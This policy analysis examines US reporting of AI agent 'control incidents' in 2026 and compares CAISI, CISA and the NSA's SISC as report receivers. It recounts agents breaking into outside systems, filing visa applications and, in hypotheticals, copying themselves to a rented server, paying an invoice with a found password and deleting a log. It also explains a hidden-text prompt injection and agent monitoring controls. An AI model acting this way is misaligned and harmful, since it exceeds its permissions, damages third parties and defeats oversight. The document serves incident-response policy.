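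There is reason to think the true number is higher. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though probably not all were as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. The cases in the table come from just two companies, which may have looked harder for incidents or been more candid about them than others, so the table isn't good evidence that their agents behave worst. An expert whom Reuters interviewed, as Mint relayed, also suspected that leading companies had experienced other incidents that they had not detected or disclosed.

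Anthropic's July review is unusual because it reports how many test runs it covered. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company examined 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access to real systems in six, four of which affected the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500. The rate can't be reliably applied to other companies or other kinds of test, but it shows how easily such events can escape notice. Anthropic later searched more widely and found more cases, though milder ones.

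The review also worked only because Anthropic had kept its transcripts. A company that deleted such records after two months could not have found the April breach in July. EU rules require some AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

A duty to report would solve only part of this problem. Companies cannot report incidents they have not found, so the law would also have to make them keep records and search them, as Anthropic did by choice. At present, a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to look for them, or decided not to disclose them. A legal duty would make silence more informative, because withholding known incidents would carry a risk of punishment.

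## The voluntary reporting channel of October 2026

The Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary system. Between 29 September and 16 October 2026, it signed an agreement with leading AI companies, set up a task force, demanded that developers disclose incidents, and published guidance inviting them to report to CAISI and the NSA. The guidance covers many events that older laws miss, but developers still don't have to report them.

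### From the Accord to the guidance

Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists its commitments: internal controls to monitor what models can do, a team in each company to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but its principles are voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). An auditor might well discover an incident, but none of these commitments covers reporting it to the government.

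On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force would review how the government currently receives reports of hacks, breaches and other incidents. It would then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, without new legislation. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, in early February 2027, though the White House can extend its work or hand its functions to an agency.

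Five days after that announcement, Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, and the Force said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*, the plan was for companies to warn the government in advance and to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) systematically.

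NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day. It probably did not come from Michael's process, which was only a day old. Members of a NIST consortium had already commented on the text, and NIST presented it as a step towards the AI Action Plan's recommendation on incident response, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* noted. The administration therefore had two efforts under way, one run from the White House and one run by the agencies.

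### Whether "must" had legal force

In its statement of 9 October, the Force called notification a critical national-security duty and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, but RMF24 noted that the statement specified no penalties.

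A White House task force needs a statute, or a regulation or order resting on one, to create a legal duty, and no account of the statement identifies any. The Force's later conduct also suggests that developers had no legal duty to report. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News. MeriTalk reported that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

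The demand might still influence companies. The Force planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can investigate companies under existing law. Clayton also rejected the idea that developers could blame an agent's autonomy. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. Given this, a general counsel would probably advise telling the White House about a serious break-in at a federal agency, but would be less sure what to do about an agent that had misbehaved on the company's own servers.

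### What Michael's process has produced

By early December the Force had announced progress on reporting but apparently no reporting procedure. On 4 November, Michael promised that the Force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He wanted the public to have confidence in the companies and warned that otherwise "535 legislators", the members of Congress, might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list would show which incidents the administration thinks companies already have to report, but there is no clear sign that the Force has published it.

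On 12 November, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, a spokesperson said. The members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. That would protect potential victims such as banks and power companies. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, claimed that the Force had urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report incidents. CNA's account doesn't support this, since it describes only options the members discussed, and only for infrastructure operators.

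The Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called a "nonbinding accord". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gave these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
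- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

None of these dates concerns reporting to the government. The controls could still help, because they are supposed to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". A company that watches for such access should find incidents sooner, and late discovery caused most of the known delays in 2026. But the company, its auditor and its board could all know about an incident without any federal agency knowing about it.

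### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them. CyberScoop called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

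The first seven practices cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. Before a run, a developer should give the agent only the access it needs, allow it to reach only approved network addresses, and assume that it will find any mistake in the set-up. Senior leaders should let the run start only if they are satisfied with the risk. While the agent works, the developer should monitor its reasoning, its outputs and the network, keep the logs out of the agent's reach, and plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. If something goes wrong, the developer should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords they accessed, and preserve the model and the records, including those of blocked actions. Before restarting, the developer should rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident,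 for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, recovery needs extra care, because the wrong correction could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

The last three practices concern reporting, and developers should follow them throughout an incident rather than only at the end:

- Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were only a stepping stone to the final target. It should give their response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as evaluation partners and cloud hosts.
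- Practice 9 is to notify the government. The developer should first make any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA and reports to law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it compromised.
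- Practice 10 is to share information with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

During the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had already done much of what practices 8 and 10 recommend. The main addition is practice 9, which names who in the federal government should receive a developer's explanation of its own agent's behaviour.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably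 foreseeable or imminent risk of one", as quoted by National Law Review.

Hoefer pointed out that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The document's examples also go beyond computer security, and include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. Northgate's agent that copied itself to a rented server would almost certainly qualify, although no federal law clearly requires a report.

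The word "uninstructed" excludes many actions, as another imaginary test at Northgate shows. The company asks a bookkeeping agent to match invoices with payments in a copy of its accounts, and forbids it to pay anyone. A supplier's $4,200 invoice has no matching payment. The agent finds a password for Northgate's real bank account in an old email, logs in and pays the supplier so that the books balance. Nobody told it to do this, and the payment broke an explicit rule that defined its task. If $4,200 is enough to make the action significant, this is a control incident.

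Suppose instead that a fraudster sent the invoice and hid instructions in it, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to settle the bill today using the password in the March e-mail. The agent follows them, and $4,200 again leaves the account. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The guidance treats the payment as instructed because the instruction came from an adversarial source, so the payment falls outside the definition. Northgate might report it to CISA as a cyber incident, but practice 9 does not ask for a control-incident report to CAISI or SISC.

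Separating the two events is useful because the first shows what the model may do by itself and the second shows how well it resists deception, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. But both payments look identical on the bank statement. Northgate cannot tell which event it has until someone reads everything the agent read, so a cautious company would report early and correct the classification later. The events also share a cause, since Northgate had left a working password within the agent's reach both times. CAISI and SISC would learn less about how often that happens if they heard only about the first kind of event.

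Some events would be both. If the fraudster's text asked only for the payment, and the agent then deleted the log entry without being told to, the deletion could still be a control incident. National Law Review describes the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and here it did, after following someone else's instruction. It would be a near-miss if the agent found the password and wrote in its reasoning that it would pay the bill, but the test reached its time limit first.

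TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticised the exclusion of prompt injections. It also objected that the guidance is not addressed to organisations like the summer's victims, which were not training or evaluating agents when they were hit. That objection seems partly unfair, because practice 8 tells developers to notify those victims. But the document offers little help to a victim that notices an agent first, as Hugging Face did. Michael's process might eventually cover more, since the Force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks.

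### Where a voluntary report goes

Suppose Northgate decides to report the first payment, which its agent made unprompted. Its lawyers find that the law doesn't require a report. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, because the rule that would extend the duty to companies is still under review. But Northgate can voluntarily tell CISA about the misuse of the bank password.

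To report an incident, an engineer fills in a form on CISA's portal. This takes about 30 minutes, including the time to gather information, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). She doesn't need an account, but signing in lets her save a draft, follow the report's progress and get back in touch with CISA. The agency also accepts reports by e-mail.

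She then turns to the voluntary report about the agent's behaviour, which should go to both CAISI and SISC. The detailed summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA mention no form, contact address, deadline or agency promise to investigate. They may have left out an address as too minor, but they would probably have mentioned a deadline or a promise to investigate if there were one.

| What Northgate needs | Report to CAISI and SISC | Voluntary report to CISA |
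|---|---|---|
| A form | None mentioned | Online questionnaire |
| An address | None mentioned | Web portal and e-mail |
| A deadline | None mentioned | None for voluntary reports |
| Confidentiality | No protection mentioned | Protection from disclosure available for some information |
| A lead agency | Two recipients, neither named as the lead | CISA |
| A duty to act on the report | None mentioned | None mentioned; CISA uses reports to warn potential targets |

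The missing form is a small problem. Staff at the several developers CAISI already deals with presumably know whom to call, though staff at a newer company may not. Reports written in different ways are also hard to compare, and CAISI and SISC would need something like CISA's questionnaire to notice that agents from three developers had exploited the same flaw.

The lack of a lead agency could cause more serious trouble. CAISI and SISC might each assume that the other is handling the bank password, CAISI because it sounds like a security matter and SISC because the problem arose in a test. The Force has also demanded disclosure but, as far as is publicly known, has not named an office to receive the reports. By late October, a careful developer might therefore have contacted CISA, CAISI, SISC and the White House about one incident and still not known which would respond.

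Confidentiality is probably the largest obstacle. CISA can protect some submissions under its programme for critical infrastructure information, but Northgate would have to check that a report about its own agent qualifies. General rules on confidential business information might protect reports to CAISI and SISC if a journalist asked for a copy, but would not necessarily keep them out of a lawsuit. National Law Review noted that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, and advised companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sound advice for the company, but it could leave CAISI with a shorter and less candid report.

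A related law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA. It supports the exchange of information about digital threats among companies and with the government. Among other things, it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. Even if Congress extended it, Northgate's lawyers would still have to decide whether a report of an unprompted payment by the company's own agent counts as threat information.

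No public evidence shows that CAISI or SISC has received a report through the new channel, but companies would expect the agencies to keep voluntary reports private, so some may have been sent. There have been events to report. A TechRadar article counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimated that the true number was over 80. Many of those events preceded the guidance, but companies could still use practice 9 to report later findings about them. CAISI could show whether companies are using the channel by publishing the number of reports it receives each quarter, without naming any company.

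### What NIST found in May and plans next

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. NIST published its findings and plans that autumn as Internal Report 8621. Participants had warned about several of the problems that investigators faced in the summer, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

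The first was detection. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, computers and user accounts, and may miss a hidden instruction or a change in a model's behaviour. Containment is also difficult, because an agent can work through many connected services and isolating one computer may not stop it. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, since the same model can behave differently when run again, which makes the original records more important. Participants therefore wanted companies to record an agent's reasoning, preserve evidence and keep track of which models, data and suppliers they use.

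Participants also called for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, coordinated ways to share information, contracts that specify which supplier must notify whom, and consistent terms for classifying incidents. The October guidance supplies some of these terms. A common format would help Northgate's engineer, who otherwise has to decide for herself what CAISI and SISC need to know.

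MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* described NIST's main plan, which is to update Special Publication 800-61, its general guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The fraudster's invoice would probably belong in Part A and the unprompted payment in Part B, so the revised guide could cover both, while the October definition covers only one.

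The plans also include a standing community that would run workshops and exercises, a consortium group on monitoring and containing agents, and possible changes to NIST's guide to managing logs. NIST will also examine how information about AI incidents should be shared and reported, including what technical evidence a report should contain. This work could eventually produce a good template for reports. But the plans consist of guidance, research and meetings, and none of them would require a developer to send anyone a completed report.

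### A legal benchmark or an open gap

An article in National Law Review argues that courts and others will probably use the document to judge whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, even though the document says it is not legal or compliance guidance. The document's definitions could also appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawyers' requests for evidence.

If the town sued Northgate over the chlorine in its drinking water, the town's lawyer could ask why the agent could reach the internet when three federal agencies had recommended a strict list of approved addresses. Northgate could reply that the recommendation was voluntary, but a jury might still find the company careless for not following it. An insurer could ask how many control incidents the company had in the past year and charge more if there were nine. For these reasons, a company might adopt the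 practices even if no regulator required them.

This argument is convincing for containment and monitoring, but much weaker for reporting to the government. A lawsuit generally needs someone who has suffered harm, and a near-miss may have harmed nobody. Even an injured person would have to show that a report to CAISI would have prevented her injury, which is hard when no agency has publicly promised to act on such reports. A court can also judge only the incidents that become known, so a developer that stays silent may never be sued. Fear of lawsuits could therefore discourage the reports that practice 9 asks for.

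Contracts and insurance could avoid some of these problems, since a customer or insurer can require a developer to report an incident before anyone is hurt. But the report would go only to the customer or insurer unless the contract also required the developer to tell an agency.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argued in October that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government. The new guidance makes that collaboration easier for companies that want it. GovAI found that existing reporting regimes, including some mandatory ones, still do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the industry learns from them. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold in the state's law,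 but OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

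## Whether a standards body could receive the reports

The October guidance names CAISI as one of two places to send a report about a control incident, although CAISI has no enforcement powers, no reporting rules and no staff who respond to emergencies. The lack of enforcement powers matters least, because the agency that receives reports can work with a regulator that has them. Only Congress can impose a general duty on developers to report to CAISI. The lack of emergency staff is the best reason to let another agency receive reports first.

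### What CAISI would do well

Suppose Northgate reports the waterworks break-in and an official wants to know whether the agent would do it again. CAISI could run the same model in the same simulation a hundred times and count how often it tried the password. If it tried only once, Northgate may have had bad luck, but if it tried sixty times, the model does this often, and models that other companies trained in similar ways may do it too. Few federal offices could run this test, because it takes access to the model and people who know how to test one.

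CAISI already does related work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tests of how well agents withstand new kinds of attack. An investigator would need much the same skill to tell whether a bookkeeping agent was hijacked or paid the invoice unprompted. CAISI's staff also know the developers' engineers through the testing agreements, which should help in an emergency. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise, found that "established relationships are key to effective coordination". A few companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposed making CAISI the government's own centre of that expertise and its lead agency on AI risks.

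Companies may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. Northgate's engineers might tell a CAISI tester, but not a prosecutor, about the supervisor who ignored the agent's two earlier attempts. No public evidence shows that any developer took an incident to CAISI, so the events of 2026 don't support this idea. Aviation has a much longer record against which to check it.

### The pilot's report to NASA

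In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. The following year it handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots.

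FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems, so it covers near-misses. NASA receives the reports, now generally more than 10,000 a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. Its analysts remove the names of people and companies, add the reports to a public database and send warnings to regulators and the industry. According to NASA, the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

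The FAA promises not to use a report, or information derived from it, to discipline anyone, as NASA (2021) explained. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. NASA and Shackelford give these conditions for the waiver:

- The violation was inadvertent.
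- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or raise doubts about whether the pilot was fit to hold a licence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the event.

NASA does not protect reports of accidents and crimes. It forwards them, with names attached, to the agencies responsible.

The system depends heavily on the FAA, which NASA says funds it and offers the protection from fines and action against a licence. NASA does not check whether a report is true. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, NASA's task is to inform authorities that can investigate and decide whether to act. The voluntary system supplements other reporting. According to NASA slides (2016), the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board handle accidents, while NASA collects reports of lesser incidents and warning signs.

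Aviation therefore shows that the body receiving reports doesn't need enforcement powers if a separate regulator has them. A pilot files a report partly because the FAA might otherwise suspend her licence. Northgate has no federal licence to lose, so CAISI can't offer it comparable protection. Congress could change this by passing a law that fines companies that hide incidents and spares those that report promptly. Until then, reporting to CAISI is less risky for companies because it can't punish them, but they have little reason to do it.

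CAISI is also closer to the enforcers than NASA is. The aviation and railway regulators chose NASA as an independent third party because the public trusted it, and NASA is outside their department. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, are both in the Commerce Department and answer to its secretary. After the secretary's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, a developer could reasonably fear that anything it tells CAISI will reach him.

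Removing names would protect AI developers less well, because there are so few of them. A report about an agent that trained on a simulated waterworks would identify Northgate to many people in the industry. The waiver's conditions would also need to change. A 10-day limit that runs from the event would have excluded the April break-in that Anthropic discovered in July. Northgate might also be unable to show that its conduct was inadvertent, because its supervisor had ignored the earlier attempts.

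### NIST's powers after a building collapse

NIST investigates building failures as well as writing standards. Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act in 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center. The act allows NIST's director to send a team to investigate a building failure that killed many people or could easily have done so. The team can enter the site, inspect records, take away evidence and use subpoenas. It looks for the technical cause and recommends improvements to building codes and practice, but does not decide who was at fault. Nobody can use its report in a lawsuit for damages.

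The act shows that Congress can give a standards body compulsory powers without making it a regulator. A similar law for AI could let CAISI demand Northgate's logs and question the supervisor, while keeping its findings out of the town's lawsuit over the chlorine. CAISI could also use these powers to carry out the independent investigations that GovAI wants.

It would not make CAISI a receiver of reports, though. NIST doesn't need to be told about a building collapse, which everyone can see, but only Northgate knows what its agent did. Building investigations are also slow. Champlain Towers South in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021, killing 98 people, and NIST's team was still working on the case four years later. That pace may be suitable when the cause of a disaster is hard to determine, but nine waterworks with exposed passwords need a call the same day.

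### The vulnerability database's backlog

NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, which has to process new public reports of software flaws every day. NIST adds details that security teams rely on, such as how serious each flaw is and which products have it. This is a kind of triage, and for years the agency largely kept up.

In February 2024 NIST cut back sharply on this work, blaming the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. By May, it had not analysed 11,885 (93%) of the 12,720 new records since the slowdown, according to the security company VulnCheck. NIST hired a contractor and aimed to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed the target. By November it again had enough analysts to handle new records, but not the thousands of older ones. In March 2025 it reported that submissions had grown by 32% in 2024 and that the backlog was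 still growing. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every record and gave priority to the most important ones, such as those for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

NIST kept updating the database during the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, while many other services stopped, so the database does not prove that NIST is incapable of operational work. But a backlog of incident reports would be more dangerous than a backlog of flaws, because the flaws are public before NIST analyses them and other people can study them in the meantime. A confidential report that nobody at CAISI opens may be known only to the company that sent it.

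CAISI would probably receive far fewer records. TechRadar's count of 30 to 80 agent incidents between July and October 2026 is roughly two to five a week. A few good analysts could read that many, and the four-month total is less than NASA receives in a day. The number could rise quickly if a law covered every near-miss or if companies that only use AI agents also had to report. Congress would have to increase CAISI's funding as the workload grew. The think tank IFP has estimated that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year just for its existing Action Plan tasks on AI readiness.

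### Who else could read the report

Before sending CAISI a candid report, Northgate's lawyers will ask whether journalists, plaintiffs or regulators could get hold of it.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would often include a report that Northgate has kept private. CAISI would still have to consider each request and might have to defend a refusal in court. If Northgate's testing agreement were a cooperative research agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories often use, another statute would protect confidential business information that CAISI obtained through the agreement. The public does not know which testing agreements take that form.

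Those rules offer little help in a lawsuit. The town could ask Northgate for its copy of the report and the records behind it. The October guidance asks developers to preserve records that would help the town's lawyers as well as investigators. National Law Review advised companies to reconcile that request with their rules for keeping evidence in litigation.

No general rule stops CAISI from passing the report to a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission might then open an investigation, or the Commerce Department might decide that the model needs an export licence. CAISI could promise not to share the report, but a later Commerce secretary could drop that policy.

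A company that reports to CISA can get much stronger protection. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that a company volunteers about the security of critical infrastructure, if the company asks for protection and the information qualifies. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reports, has its own protections, which also cover voluntary reports about cyber incidents. The table compares the three systems; the CIRCIA entries assume that its reporting system is running.

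| Northgate's worry | Voluntary report to CAISI | Report to CISA under CIRCIA | For comparison, a pilot's report to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist requests it | CAISI can probably withhold it, after reviewing the request | CIRCIA exempts it from disclosure | NASA publishes it without names |
| A plaintiff wants to use it | No special protection | The report stays out of evidence, but the underlying facts and records do not | Removing names makes it hard to use |
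| A regulator wants to use it | No general bar | Regulators generally may not act on information that they got only from the report | The FAA may not use it for discipline, except after accidents and crimes |
| It contains lawyers' advice | Sending it may waive legal privilege | Sending it does not waive privilege | Rarely relevant |

CISA's protections depend on what the report is about. Northgate's account of a stolen password would have a good chance of qualifying, but an account of a model that lied to its testers without breaking into anything probably would not. Congress could extend the same protections to reports about AI control incidents, whichever agency received them. It should still allow the underlying facts to be used in court, as it did for cyber reports. Otherwise, a company could keep its most damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

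### Who answers at two in the morning

Suppose Northgate discovers the break-in at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, while the agent is still inside the plant's controls. Someone has to answer the telephone, understand what an agent can do with a valid password and reach the plant operator. If a foreign government might have the same password, that person also needs a security clearance and a secure line to the intelligence agencies. CAISI can take part in classified testing, so it has access to some secure facilities and cleared people, but it has not announced an emergency desk. Keeping one seat filled at all hours takes about five people, which is a lot for a centre of CAISI's size.

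Many of the reports so far would not have needed staff on call overnight. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had caused one in May. The July attack on Hugging Face was more urgent, because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Whoever receives the reports needs a way to handle an occasional live emergency, even if most reports can wait for working hours.

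CISA has an operations centre that takes calls around the clock, and its staff work on real intrusions. For example, CISA (2025) published lessons from an incident response in which security alerts had revealed possible malicious activity. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to secure their systems, but it can only advise a private company or a town. CISA official Nick Andersen said the agency's planned reporting rule for companies would help it assist victims and quickly warn others, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

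CISA also has serious weaknesses. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed roughly $2.68 billion for the agency, with more than $60 million to fill critical positions, according to MeriTalk. Congress had not passed that proposal, and new recruits would need time to learn about frontier models.

CISA's reporting form was not designed for AI either. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, none of them run by NIST. CISA's form accepted only security incidents, did not allow anonymous reports and had 18 to 20 required fields, compared with four on one of OpenAI's forms. CISA has since revised its questionnaire, so the count may have changed. The AI researchers the team spoke to were also less likely than software-security experts to know that they could report to CISA.

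CISA also had trouble receiving a report about an incident of its own. A contractor had copied some of the agency's passwords and cloud keys to a public code-sharing website. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found them, and nine notification e-mails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). He wrote to the contractor, tried a CISA platform meant for flaws in other organisations' products, and finally involved a journalist, whose inquiry on 15 May prompted the agency to act.

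In July, CISA's acting technology and security chiefs admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Their account, reprinted in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, also says that staff had to write a plan for this kind of incident during its early stages. They found no sign that anyone had used the keys outside CISA's own systems. The admission concerned reports about CISA itself, and the agency's national portal for other organisations' incidents may work much better. Still, the researcher used the wrong channel, and nobody redirected the report in time. An AI developer could easily have the same problem, since its incident may not look like an ordinary cyberattack.

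The SISC belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency with secure networks, cleared staff and people on duty at all hours. The SISC is better placed than CAISI to judge whether a foreign government is exploiting an AI agent's mistake. The NSA has not said publicly how many people the SISC employs or who would read a developer's report. Companies with foreign customers may hesitate to send details of their systems to an agency that spies on foreigners.

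In November 2026, mishandled software updates disrupted the NSA's classified communications network, and the agency told non-essential day staff to stay at home, according to CNN's reporting in Hindustan Times' *NSA outage disrupts US intelligence facility supporting Middle East operations*. Backup systems let officials keep sharing information. The outage counts slightly against the SISC, but it is a good reason to have a second route for urgent reports.

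| What the receiver needs | CAISI | CISA | SISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of frontier models | Strong, from testing them | More limited | Not publicly known, though the NSA helps run classified cyber tests |
| Staff on call at all hours | None announced | Yes | The NSA has them; the SISC's own arrangements are not public |
| Secure systems and clearances | Some, for classified tests | Yes | Yes |
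| A public reporting form | None | Yes, for security incidents | None |
| Power to demand records from a developer | None | Subpoenas once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, but only if the developer failed to report an incident in its own systems | None announced |
| Authority over responders | None | Can direct federal civilian agencies; advises others | Mainly over national-security systems, through the NSA |

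On this comparison, CISA is best placed to receive an urgent report, and CAISI is best placed to work out why the agent acted as it did. CAISI could have its own emergency desk, but it would duplicate CISA's.

### Commerce's interests and the White House's

Some members of the House Science Committee worry that the Commerce Department's main mission could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. That mission, as quoted by Transformer, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". A department that wants American AI to sell well abroad has a reason to call an embarrassing incident minor. Congress has acted on similar concerns before. It broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1996 it removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties.

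The conflict matters most for an agency that sets rules and penalties, and CAISI does neither. But an agency that receives reports still decides which are urgent, whom to warn and whether a company's explanation is good enough. A law could limit that discretion by requiring the agency to forward every report above a fixed threshold within, say, a day. Naming two recipients creates confusion over which should act first, but it would also help limit discretion, because a Commerce official could not quietly shelve a report that the SISC also had.

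According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department. The Energy Department has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move could reduce the conflict with Commerce's mission, but it would disrupt a small centre whose most valuable assets are its staff and their contacts.

It is harder to protect CAISI from the White House. Officials stopped it from publishing reports on American models, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision on Mythos and Fable. If only CAISI received incident reports, a president's advisers might tell it to keep a favoured company's incident quiet or to exaggerate a rival's. CAISI has recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, which would make either easier.

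But CISA and the NSA answer to the same president. Trump dismissed the NSA's director in April 2025, and CISA's staff was cut under his administration. Moving the reports to either agency would not protect them from political interference. Writing the receiver's basic duties into law would help more, because an official could then forward a report or warn a victim without anyone's permission. Egan and colleagues also recommended regular reports to Congress on AI risks and stronger protection for whistleblowers. An engineer could then still tell someone if Northgate's managers or the receiver suppressed a report.

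Advisers could still ignore CAISI's analysis when deciding what to do about a company. That would be a poor use of its expertise, but much less harmful than suppressing a warning, because the plants would already have their new passwords by then.

### CAISI analyses, another agency receives

The government could have CISA receive the reports and coordinate the response, while CAISI studies the model. Egan and colleagues proposed a partly similar arrangement, with CAISI as the technical centre, AI companies helping to update CISA's response plans, and a separate mechanism for reviewing incidents afterwards. They also wanted the White House science office to plan with CAISI for compulsory information-sharing, in case voluntary arrangements failed.

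Under this arrangement, the waterworks incident might go as follows:

1. Northgate files one report through CISA's portal, or telephones if the agent is still active.
2. CISA's duty officer warns the plants and the Environmental Protection Agency, and calls a CAISI analyst who is on call that week.
3. CAISI asks for the model and the agent's log. If Northgate refuses, CISA compels it to hand over the log.
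4. CAISI reruns the simulation and finds that the model tries stray passwords in most runs.
5. CISA warns other operators, while CAISI tells other developers to delete the contractor's file, without naming Northgate.

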